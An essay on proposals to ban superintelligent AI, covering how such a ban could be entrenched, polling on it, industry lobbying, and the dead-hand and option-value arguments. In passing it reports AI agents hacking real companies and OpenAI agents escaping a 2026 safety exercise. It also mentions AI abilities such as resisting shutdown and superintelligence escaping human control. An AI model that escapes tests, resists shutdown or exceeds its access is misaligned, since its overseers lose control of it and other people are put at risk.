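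Even the meaning of "superintelligence" has become less stable. The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026) reports that President Trump announced at the United Nations that AI would be renamed "superintelligence". The executive order that followed did not change the legal definition of AI, and courts would apply the definition in the ban. But if agencies call every chatbot superintelligence, voters may find a ban on superintelligence absurd, and a later Congress would have an excuse to rewrite it.

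One safeguard is to make the ban easier to tighten than to loosen. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the computing limit to compensate for better algorithms, and it mentions no power to raise the limit. This would prevent the agency from openly relaxing the ban, but a captured or underfunded agency could still weaken it by leaving the limit unchanged as algorithms improve.

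Drafters could deal with inaction by writing the reductions into the law. For example, Miotti's upper limit could fall sixfold every year unless members voted to change the schedule, reaching about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations after five years. If the computing needed had fallen only threefold a year, that limit would be about 32 times stricter than necessary and would ban many harmless systems, whose developers would want the whole law repealed. If it had fallen twentyfold a year, the limit would be about 400 times too loose. The schedule would still need correcting, but if the conference deadlocked, the ban would get stricter instead of weaker, and its opponents would have to win a vote to stop that.

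## Public support and organised interests

Most Americans tell pollsters they would ban or delay superintelligence, but many prefer strict safety standards when a survey offers that choice. A ban would also need defenders decades from now, when the danger might seem remote and the companies that opposed it could still be rich. Some laws gain defenders by giving people something they would hate to lose, but a ban on superintelligence would probably do this less well than most laws.

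### How laws create their own defenders

Congress could repeal Social Security, the American public pension, by the same procedure as any other statute. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, use it as an example of functional entrenchment because politicians still find it very hard to cut. President Franklin Roosevelt intended it to be hard to cut. Workers pay a tax toward their pensions throughout their careers, so they feel entitled to the money and resist politicians who threaten it. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" when a law creates or strengthens groups that later defend it.

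Levinson and Sachs also imagine a coalition that holds power briefly and wants its climate policy to survive. It could create tradeable emission permits, which would give some companies a reason to lobby for the system. It could drive polluting industries abroad, where they would have less influence on American politics, or hand its rules to a sympathetic agency.

An AI ban could weaken organised support for its own repeal. Companies that depend on selling ever more capable models would shrink, leaving less money for lobbying and fewer employees and investors who wanted repeal. But the ban would defeat its purpose if it drove these companies abroad.

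The new department in the American bill would have its own reasons to defend the ban. In Sanders and Casar's outline, its staff would monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Congress would probably consult them before lifting the ban. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's theory that successful social movements produce major statutes, and that the agencies carrying out these statutes help to entrench them. But the new department would also license companies to build other advanced AI, and regulators who deal with an industry every day, and may later work for it, sometimes come to share its views.

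Workers who fear automation might also defend the ban, especially through unions. But a translator who still has a job cannot tell whether the ban saved it, whereas a retiree would notice a missing pension payment. A ban that covered only superintelligence would also still let companies replace people with existing AI.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik compared reforms that lasted with reforms that were later undone. Airline deregulation lasted partly because Congress abolished the old regulator and new airlines built their businesses around open competition. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks, but Congress later restored or replaced a number of them. The groups that wanted tax breaks still existed, and most taxpayers had gained too little from the reform to fight for it. An AI ban looks more like the tax reform, since it would impose large losses on a few companies to protect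 everyone from a disaster that had not happened.

### The reward for lifting a ban

A ban could also make its opponents lobby harder. Today, a company that builds a more powerful AI system soon faces rivals with similar ones. Under a ban, the first company to win an exemption might have no legal competitors. A company would therefore have a stronger reason to lobby for its own exemption than for a general repeal, which would help its rivals equally.

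Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* reported in March 2026 that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion. A ban would reduce the value of some of that investment, although much of the equipment could still run permitted AI. Chips become outdated within several years, so the wish to rescue old investments would fade, but the prospect of future profits would grow as superintelligence became cheaper to build. The four companies could also use income from their other large businesses to fund lobbying while they waited for repeal.

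Opponents could organise before the ban's defenders did. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health programme for older people, and charged better-off retirees for much of the cost. Those retirees protested, and Congress repealed most of the law the next year. AI investors would lose money as soon as a ban passed, while inspectors and workers whose jobs it protected would take years to become an effective lobby. A ban adopted before companies had invested so much would have faced weaker opposition.

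### What surveys have found

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released a survey alongside the Statement on Superintelligence. The survey report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that 64% of adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until people could control it and make it safe. Only 30% chose "never", the answer closest to a permanent ban.

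The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the result when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently based this on the finding that only 5% supported the current unregulated development, but the same survey classed 16% of adults as wanting superhuman AI developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

In a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported the American bill, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. But the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the results cannot show how many people would support the ban alone.

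AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides the best evidence on how wording affects support, because it tested several versions of the choice on the same voters. They preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, to no regulation by a wide margin, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by a similarly wide margin. Yet 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. Support for holding AI back therefore ranged from 21% to 82% within one survey, depending on the question and the alternative offered.

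Part of that range comes from the format, since people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them. The comparison with standards is also flawed, because it described standards that would include guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, and supporters of a ban doubt that such guardrails exist. Voters who chose standards may have wanted the same protection as the ban's supporters but believed they could get it while giving up less.

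Other polls have also found more support for slowing down than for stopping, including Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which offered four options, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, in September. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that mentioning competition with China did not change many minds in a Fox News poll, but that question offered a "careful" approach, which could mean far less than a ban. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a more direct question from a second Bryson Gillette survey.

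| Survey | Sample | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, Sept–Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | When to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once safe and controllable |
| Fox News, Dec 2025 (Balara) | Registered voters | Careful development, or rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban until proved safe, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
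| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Ban, or mandatory standards | 21% to 66% |
| Data for Progress, Sept 2026 (Common Dreams) | Over 1,300 likely voters | Temporary pause plus permanent ban | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, Sept 2026 (Mousicos) | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept 2026 | Adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

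The wording results suggest that opponents of a ban would do badly if they asked voters to leave AI unregulated. They could do much better by proposing to replace the ban with strict standards, even if the standards later turned out to be weak.

### Why current polls are a poor forecast

These surveys asked people about a ban they had never lived under. The results can help predict whether Congress might pass one, but they are weak evidence of whether voters would still want it in 2050. Prohibition also had broad support at first, but lost it within 14 years.

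Opinion about AI has already changed quickly. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. Gallup found that attitudes toward AI had improved for two years before worsening in 2026, especially among young adults. Quinnipiac's figure was 53% in September, after AI agents had hacked real companies, so a dramatic event may change general attitudes less than campaigners expect.

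Age differences in concern about AI make long-term public support harder to forecast. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Concern will fall as younger generations replace older ones if people keep their views as they age, but it may not if they become more cautious. Nobody can tell from a single survey which will happen, and Gallup's results show that young people can change their minds within a year.

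A successful ban might also weaken its own support. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien found that Americans' support for more spending in areas such as defence tends to fall after spending rises. Voters might similarly worry less about AI after a ban had kept them safe for 20 years, and start to wonder what benefits they were missing. The opposite happened with Social Security, where people could see every month what the law gave them.

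Support for a ban is not very partisan now, but it could become so, as American opinion on climate change has since the early 1990s. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that attitudes to AI have shifted along party lines since late 2024, when more Democrats than Republicans trusted AI to act in the public interest. If one party made the ban its own cause, the other might promise to repeal it.

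### Who supports and opposes a ban

Public figures who want a ban come from both the left and the right. Supporters of the 2025 statement include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Glenn Beck, a conservative commentator; and Susan Rice, a Democratic former national security adviser (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who support binding limits, up to a ban.

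The American bill's cross-party support is mostly among voters. Its lead sponsors are both progressives, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presents it as a progressive proposal. A Democrat and a Republican announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the same day, but it would create only voluntary guidelines, according to Common Dreams.

Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that many leading Democrats have avoided taking a position on a pause. This may change. When Sanders proposed a moratorium on data centers in late 2025, most Democrats who were asked rejected it. By August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum were calling for pauses in their states.

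People join this coalition for different reasons, including jobs, electricity bills, religion, national security and fear of extinction. This variety helps it grow but also gives opponents ways to divide it. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters would ban local data centers if the alternative was no AI rules. Support fell to 38% when the alternative included safety standards and job protections such as retraining. A government could similarly satisfy unions with job guarantees, or generals with a military exemption, leaving only the people worried about extinction to defend the ban.

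Opponents of a ban stress the benefits people would lose. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called the bill "a profound mistake" because better AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Local governments want tax revenue from data centers, and construction unions want the work. But 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

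### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors have started to spend heavily on elections, though not mainly over a superintelligence ban. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns), wants to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. OpenAI's president and some of its investors fund the network. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million.

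Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost, but the money drew attention to AI as an issue. The networks then became more cautious, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis.

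*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had an interest in saying so, and the candidates may have lost for other reasons. Still, the results suggest that AI money cannot easily win an election when voters are paying attention to AI. It might work better years after a ban, when fewer voters would be paying attention.

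The industry could also spend far more on politics. The $50.7 million that both networks spent on the primaries was less than one ten-thousandth of the $650 billion that the four technology companies planned to spend. The money comes from different donors, so this comparison shows only scale. But if lifting a ban were worth even 1% of that planned investment, companies could profitably spend more than a hundred times as much as the networks did.

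## Whether one generation may bind the next

The dead hand objection is that the past has no right to bind the living. It has little force against a ban on superintelligence that a later legislature could repeal, but much more against a ban that nobody could ever lawfully lift. The best replies defend binding later generations to rules that keep self-government working. The moral case for entrenching an AI ban therefore depends largely on whether the ban is such a rule or a policy that later voters should be free to reconsider.

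### Jefferson's nineteen years

On 6 September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote to James Madison about whether one generation may bind another. Jefferson, in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and take what it produces without owning it outright. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

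1. The living have the use of the earth, and the dead have no rights over it.
2. By natural right, nobody can make the next occupants of their land pay their debts. Otherwise one person could use up the produce of several generations.
3. A society has no rights beyond those of its members added together.
4. Constitutions and laws govern only people and property, and both belong to the living.
5. Therefore a generation's laws, like its debts, lose their authority when that generation ends.

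To work out when a generation ends, Jefferson first imagined people who were all born on the same day, came of age at 21 and died at 55. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Since people actually come of age and die every day, he decided that a generation ends when half of the adults alive at the start have died. Using the French naturalist Buffon's mortality table, he calculated that this would take 18 years and eight months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He called any law enforced for longer "an act of force, and not of right".

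People live much longer now. If most adults reach their early eighties, the same method gives a limit of roughly 30 to 35 years, so an AI ban passed in 2026 would expire by about 2060.

One reply is that laws don't need to expire because later generations can repeal them. Jefferson answered that repeal is a poor substitute for expiry, since factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from getting its way. This is a fair point about an AI ban. If the ban's supporters controlled one chamber of Congress, it could survive for years after most voters had turned against it.

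Jefferson's time limit is harder to defend, because generations overlap and any date for the end of one is partly arbitrary. Under this limit, a law would fully bind someone who was 20 when it passed and had no say in it, then lose all its authority over that person at 39.

### Paine and the French constitution of 1793

Thomas Paine's version of the objection condemns far fewer laws. He was answering Edmund Burke, who had cited a century-old declaration in which the English Parliament submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary "for ever". Paine, in *The Rights of Man*, called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies. He reasoned as follows:

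1. A law gets its authority from the consent of the people living under it.
2. People who are not yet born cannot consent to anything.
3. The living consent to an old law by leaving it in force when they could repeal it.
4. They cannot consent in this way to a law that nobody may repeal.
5. Therefore a clause that claims to bind posterity forever is void.

The American and British bills would pass this test, because a later legislature could repeal either of them. An unamendable ban would fail it.

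Paine also accepted some obligations that outlast a legislature. In a 1786 pamphlet defending the charter of the Bank of North America, he proposed that laws last 30 years, about one generation. But he distinguished laws from contracts that a legislature makes on the people's behalf. A later legislature could not cancel such a contract by itself, just as a person cannot escape a contract by hiring a new agent. A treaty against superintelligence would resemble the bank's charter in this respect, since other countries would have given something up in return.

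The French constitution of 1793 included the objection in its *Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen*. Article 28 states that a people always has the right to change its constitution, and concludes that "one generation cannot subject to its law the future generations." The wording is close to that of a January 1793 draft, *Plan of a Declaration*, which Paine and Condorcet probably wrote together. The article had little chance to be tested, because the French legislature suspended constitutional rule that October because of the war, according to *Constitution of 1793*.

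Article 28 is itself a rule for later generations, though a fairly harmless one, because it leaves their choices open. A duty to write a new constitution every 20 years would restrict them more. *La «constitución generacional» en el pensamiento revolucionario francés* describes how French revolutionaries debated whether they could require their successors to periodically renew the constitution. The idea still has supporters, including the political theorist Richard Tuck, who favours a referendum in each generation on fundamental constitutional questions, according to the blogger dhalikias (2025).

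### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison answered in February 1790 that the principle was a great one but did not fit human affairs. If all laws expired on a fixed date, most property rights would lapse too unless the legislature renewed the laws in time. People who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. The obstacles that made repeal difficult would also make renewal difficult, so a majority could lose laws it wanted to keep. An AI ban that expired every 19 years would have this weakness, because its opponents would only need to block the renewal.

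Madison also rejected Jefferson's premise that the earth belongs to the living. He argued that nature gives the living only the land in its natural state, and that the improvements they inherit from earlier people come with obligations. Some debts also benefit people who are not yet born, such as money borrowed to repel a conquest whose evils would last for generations. Madison thought the dead could place obligations on the living as long as these did not exceed the benefits the dead had left them.

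Supporters of an AI ban could compare it to that war debt. Later generations would give up the benefits of superintelligence and in return inherit a world that people still controlled. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters believe. But a country eventually pays off a war debt, whereas a permanent ban would deprive every later generation of those benefits. People in 2100 would also find it hard to check whether the ban had protected them, because nobody would know whether the disaster would have happened without it.

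Madison's best argument was that majority rule itself depends on tacit consent, which people give by not objecting. Someone born into a society never agreed to obey its majority, so without tacit consent every newcomer would have to approve the rule expressly. Jefferson's theory also relied on majority rule, since it let a majority bind everyone else for 19 years.

Silence is weaker evidence of consent when objecting would achieve nothing. Thirteen American states can block a constitutional amendment, and the 13 smallest have less than 5% of the country's population. If most Americans wanted to lift a constitutional ban and could not, its survival would be little evidence that they consented to it. They would also have less reason to blame the dead, because a living minority would be keeping the ban in force. *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (Holmes, 1988) lists as a separate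 puzzle why a minority of fellow citizens should be able to prevent amendments.

### Ulysses and the sirens

In Greek myth, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens sing without steering toward them and drowning. The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster used the story in 1979 to explain precommitment, and constitutional theorists adopted it. Defenders of a permanent AI ban compare the ban to the rope and commercial or military pressure to the sirens' song.

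Holmes offered a more democratic version of the argument. Some rules, such as "no smoking", restrict what people could already do, while others, such as the chess rule that bishops move diagonally, make an activity possible. Holmes thought many constitutional limits were of the second kind, because voters cannot govern themselves without fair elections and free debate. *Passions and Constraint*, St. John's review of Holmes's later book, explains that Holmes defended limits on majorities as a means of making democracy work, whereas other liberals based them on individual rights. Founders who settle the procedures also save their successors from having to reinvent them.

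Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, attacked the comparison with Ulysses in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses binds himself, knows exactly how the song will affect him, and will be glad of the ropes afterwards, but a society that entrenches a rule binds other people, who may disagree with it for good reasons. Waldron imagined a woman who settles on a religious faith after much doubt and gives a friend the key to her theology library, with orders never to return it. Years later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. She is sober and sane, and a friend who refuses is taking one side in an argument she is still having with herself. A divided society is in a similar position, except that the opposing views are held by different people.

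Elster himself came to doubt the comparison. He later argued that the people who write constitutions are usually trying to bind others.

Both stories could describe a future government that wanted to lift an AI ban. Suppose that in 2050 every major power would prefer to keep the ban, but each is about to abandon it for fear that the others will do so first. Their situation would be close to Ulysses', and they might be grateful for a rule that held them all back. If researchers had instead found a reliable way to control superintelligence, the ban's defenders would be more like the friend who won't return the key. A permanent ban would hold in both cases, so precommitment is a better defence of a ban that holds in the first case but can be lifted in the second.

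### A people that outlasts its members

In *Freedom and Time* (2001), the American law professor Jed Rubenfeld argued that a people governs itself by making commitments and living up to them over time, rather than by following the wishes of people alive now. A person who acted on every passing preference could not sustain a marriage or a career, and would not be freer for it. On this view, Americans who obey a constitution that none of them voted for are still keeping their own commitment.

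This is a good answer to Jefferson, who thought that generations relate to one another as independent nations do. It gives less support to an unamendable clause. If freedom consists partly in making commitments, each generation needs some power to make new ones, and an AI ban that nobody could alter would remove that power on one subject.

The philosophers Axel Gosseries and Iñigo González-Ricoy treat constitutional limits as a question of justice between generations. Gosseries calls constitutions double-edged swords because they can both protect and restrict later generations' power to govern themselves. Future people cannot vote now, so a rule that is hard to change may be their only protection against a government that wants to leave them its debts or a damaged climate.

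Jefferson himself wanted a rule of this kind, and suggested in the same letter that the new French constitution void any debt left unpaid after 19 years. Such a clause would restrict later legislatures, but only by stopping them from burdening the generations after them.

An AI ban could protect later generations by stopping the people of 2040 from building something that the people of 2060 might be unable to undo. But it would also restrict the people of 2060, who might reasonably want to judge the danger for themselves.

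### Clauses that nobody may amend

The constitutional scholar Richard Albert thinks unamendable clauses violate the basic promise of a constitution, that citizens can keep redefining their state. He considers them worse than entrenched statutes. A statute that requires a two-thirds legislative vote to repeal restrains only the people's representatives, and citizens can still override it by amending the constitution. They have no lawful way to override an unamendable clause.

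But Albert sees value in marking some principles as especially important, so he proposes an "entrenchment simulator", which would make certain clauses harder to amend than the rest of the constitution, but not impossible. An AI ban protected this way could express a society's strongest commitment and still be open to repeal.

Yaniv Roznai is more sympathetic to unamendable clauses. His chapter "Necrocracy or Democracy?" in *An Unamendable Constitution* (2018) assesses the dead hand objection, among others. He distinguishes the people's original power to create a constitution from the limited power to amend it, which the constitution gives to legislatures or voters. He argues that an unamendable clause limits only the power to amend, so the living can always adopt a new constitution and are not ruled by the dead.

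Roznai's distinction is persuasive for a principle such as democracy. It is reasonable to require a country that wants to abandon democracy to admit that it is founding a different state. The distinction is less persuasive for a technology ban. Americans who wanted only to permit a medical superintelligence would have to reopen every other part of their constitution, including the protections for free speech and fair trials. Even if they thought the ban was a mistake, most would probably keep it rather than take that risk.

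### What a democracy may entrench

These arguments work much better for some kinds of rule than for others. In *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, Hohnerlein (2024) proposes judging whether entrenchment is justified by what the rule does. He starts from the idea that today's minority should be able to become tomorrow's majority and change the law. Broad agreement when a constitution is adopted cannot justify taking that chance away, because the agreement may later disappear. Nor can approval by referendum, since later voters can hold referendums too.

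Hohnerlein thinks there is good reason to make a rule unamendable if it makes majority decisions acceptable to everyone, including those who lose the vote. Fair elections, political speech and respect for individuals meet this standard, but cultural traditions and economic policies generally don't, because people can reasonably disagree about them. He would allow the basic idea of free and equal people governing themselves through law to be unamendable, but not a particular arrangement such as federalism.

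The American scholar Bruce Ackerman disagrees. He sees no objection to the people entrenching even a ban on alcohol, if they decide to do so through a proper constitutional process. His view would allow them to entrench an AI ban whatever its purpose, but it would equally allow them to entrench a constitutional right to build superintelligence.

Ireland entrenched two contested policies in its constitution. The 1937 text prohibited divorce, and a 1983 amendment reinforced the existing ban on abortion. Later voters could undo these decisions because Irish amendments need only a simple majority in both houses and in a referendum. They allowed divorce under strict conditions in 1995 and let parliament legalise abortion in 2018. Hohnerlein notes that most of these changes left the question to ordinary legislation. In his view, people who disagreed with Catholic teaching could also see from the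 old clauses that the country's highest law was against them.

A clause doesn't pass the test just because it concerns democratic procedure, since rules of that kind can be unfair too. Chile's military dictatorship left behind a requirement that four sevenths of each chamber approve changes to election law. The voting system this protected usually gave each of the two leading lists one of a district's two seats, even when one list was far ahead. Right-wing parties therefore had enough seats to block reform until 2015.

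### Would an AI ban protect self-government?

Defenders of a lasting ban can argue that it is more like a rule protecting fair elections than a ban on divorce or alcohol. If a superintelligence escaped human control, later voters might be unable to decide anything. The British draft supports this argument because it defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state, which makes a ban on it similar to a ban on private armies.

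The closest comparison in Hohnerlein's article is with balanced-budget rules. Their supporters also claim to protect future democracy, because debt leaves later governments less freedom to spend. He replies that every policy changes what later governments can do, so democracy cannot require each generation to preserve all its successors' options. But he accepts a narrower principle, that a decision should not leave later governments without any chance to carry out their own ideas. Germany's Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning to financial guarantees for other countries. It ruled out only extreme risks that could destroy parliament's future control of its budget.

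Building an uncontrollable superintelligence would violate the principle that one generation may not bind the next, and far more clearly than any public debt does. The dead hand objection therefore applies to building superintelligence as well as to banning it, since the people of 2060 could not vote to repeal a system that a government had allowed in 2040.

But the argument covers only part of what the proposed bans would prohibit. The American bill also applies to superintelligence that people could control, and to weaker systems with "precursor" traits. Those provisions are much closer to economic and research policy. A legislature could entrench only a ban on AI that could overpower human institutions, and leave computing limits and licences to ordinary law. This narrower ban would be easier to justify to later generations but harder to enforce, because inspectors would need to know before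 a system was built whether people could control it.

Critics can also dispute the facts behind the argument. Nearly everyone agrees that people should govern themselves, but experts disagree about whether superintelligence would prevent it. If an uncertain threat to democracy were enough to justify entrenchment, politicians could entrench almost any policy by predicting disaster without it. Turkey's courts banned parties partly to protect the state from such threats.

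That is a serious objection to making a ban permanent but a weak one to the ban itself. People routinely take precautions against dangers that experts dispute, and the German court did not require certainty of a financial collapse. A large enough risk could justify stopping development now, but not treating the risk assessment of 2026 as final, because people in 2060 will probably know much more about whether AI can be controlled. Hohnerlein's account of individual rights suggests one compromise. Courts in several countries require governments to protect people from serious dangers but let those governments choose how. A constitution could similarly require every government to keep AI under human control, and let each generation decide whether that still required a ban.

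Later generations can use that freedom only if they are able to learn. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant argued that a clergy's oath to keep a fixed doctrine forever would be void, because one age may not put the next in a position where it cannot extend and correct its knowledge. A ban like Miotti's, which would stop large training runs but let an agency study how to control AI, might meet that standard.

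Scher and colleagues propose banning the research itself, and Barnett considers such a ban necessary for all but the shortest halts. It would be harder to defend. Studying how to control powerful systems can also reveal how to build them, so inspectors might have to stop some safety work too. The restrictions that make the ban last could then keep later generations from learning whether they still need it.

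## Which choice leaves future people more options

Banning superintelligence would usually leave later generations more options than building it, because they can repeal a law but cannot undo extinction or a permanent loss of control. That advantage shrinks as the ban gets harder to repeal, so supporters who make this argument have a reason not to make the ban permanent.

### The asymmetry argument

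A government that must decide whether to ban superintelligence before anyone knows if it is safe can make two mistakes. If it bans a technology that would have been safe, later voters lose some years of benefits but can still lift the ban and build it. If it allows a technology that people cannot control, humanity may die out or lose the power to reverse the decision. Supporters of a ban conclude that a government in doubt should choose the ban, because later governments can correct that mistake.

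This is a good argument for a ban that voters can end, but not for one that nobody may lift, because that ban would itself be close to irreversible. Even a temporary ban does some permanent harm. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that a policy's costs can be irreversible too. For example, lifting the ban in 2050 would not help someone who died in 2040 of a disease that superintelligence would have cured.

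### Option value

Economists worked out a general version of this argument while studying environmental damage. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development whose consequences would become clearer over time. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. All three found that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if the planners are not averse to risk.

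Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. A planner who preserves a piece of land today can decide again in the next period, after learning what development would be worth. A planner who develops it today has no second decision. If *D* is the later benefit of developing and *P* is the later benefit of preserving, the option value is

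E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

where E means the expected value, or probability-weighted average. The first term describes a planner who learns the facts and then picks the better choice. The second describes one who picks whichever choice looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns the facts can always ignore them and do just as well as the other.

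Option value does not settle the decision by itself. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, which a planner must then weigh against its costs. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the irreversibility effect, which favors keeping options open, holds more widely than economists had recognized, but not when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

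### A worked example

Suppose building superintelligence now has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 300. Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60, so a government whose only options were to build now or never should build now.

Now suppose a temporary ban would give researchers time to find out which case holds, but the delay would cut the benefit from 100 to 90. If superintelligence turned out to be safe, the government would lift the ban and gain 90. Otherwise it would keep the ban and lose nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. A government that waited, learned nothing and built anyway would expect to get 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 300 = 51. The option value is the difference, 30, which is the expected loss that the information prevents.

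But the ban might stay in force even after researchers had shown that superintelligence was safe. If the chance of that is *q*, waiting is worth 81(1 − *q*), which falls below 60 once *q* exceeds about 0.26. If the government instead pays the 10 in every case, for example to run inspections, waiting is worth at most 80 and the cut-off falls to about 0.22.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

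| Change to the example | Value of building now | Value of waiting if *q* = 0 | Building now is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 81 | *q* is above 0.26 |
| 2% chance of disaster | 92 | 88 | Always |
| 20% chance of disaster | 20 | 72 | *q* is above 0.72 |
| Disaster costs 1,000 | −10 | 81 | Never |
| Delay cuts the benefit to 60 | 60 | 54 | Always |
| Research detects a danger only half the time | 60 | 66 | *q* is above 0.09 |

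The result depends most on the size of the loss assigned to disaster. A loss of 300 is only three times the gain from success, and anyone who counts the lives of future generations would probably choose a far larger number. With a loss of 900 or more, building now is never better, even if the ban is certain to be permanent. People who agree about the chance of disaster can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a ban.

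The example also assumes that the government never lifts the ban while superintelligence is still dangerous, which is hard to believe given the history of repealed bans. If the chance of such a premature repeal is *s*, the ban is worth 81(1 − *q*) − 30*s*. Entrenchment makes *s* smaller but *q* larger. Each percentage point of *q* lowers the ban's value by 0.81 and each point of *s* lowers it by 0.30, so entrenching the ban is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of premature repeal by at least 2.7 points for every point it adds to the chance of needless delay. If the loss from a disaster is 3,000 instead of 300, a cut of about a quarter of a point is enough.

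### Whether waiting would teach anyone anything

Waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that arrives without development and information that comes only from development. Biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. When only development provides the information, the case for some development gets stronger. In the worked example, a ban during which nobody learned anything would be worth 51 at most, less than building immediately.

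Researchers can study today's AI models and develop theory without building anything more powerful. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to progress fastest once a sufficiently advanced system exists, because researchers could then test that system and use its abilities in their work. If so, a ban that stopped all development before that point would delay the fastest progress on safety until after the ban was lifted.

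Fisher and Hanemann add that much depends on how much development it takes to get the information. An oil company can drill a few exploratory wells before it commits to a whole field. The equivalent for AI would be to build a single system under tight containment. But a test can itself cause harm, as when OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise in 2026, and a test of superintelligence could cause the disaster it was meant to rule out.

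### Bostrom's case for building soon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the dangers of advanced AI, now argues that people alive today should often accept a high risk to get superintelligence soon. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

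His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years, since few people of that age die in any given year. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

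Bostrom then allows for waiting. Let *p* be the risk today and *d* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The delay that maximizes life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*d*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *d*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

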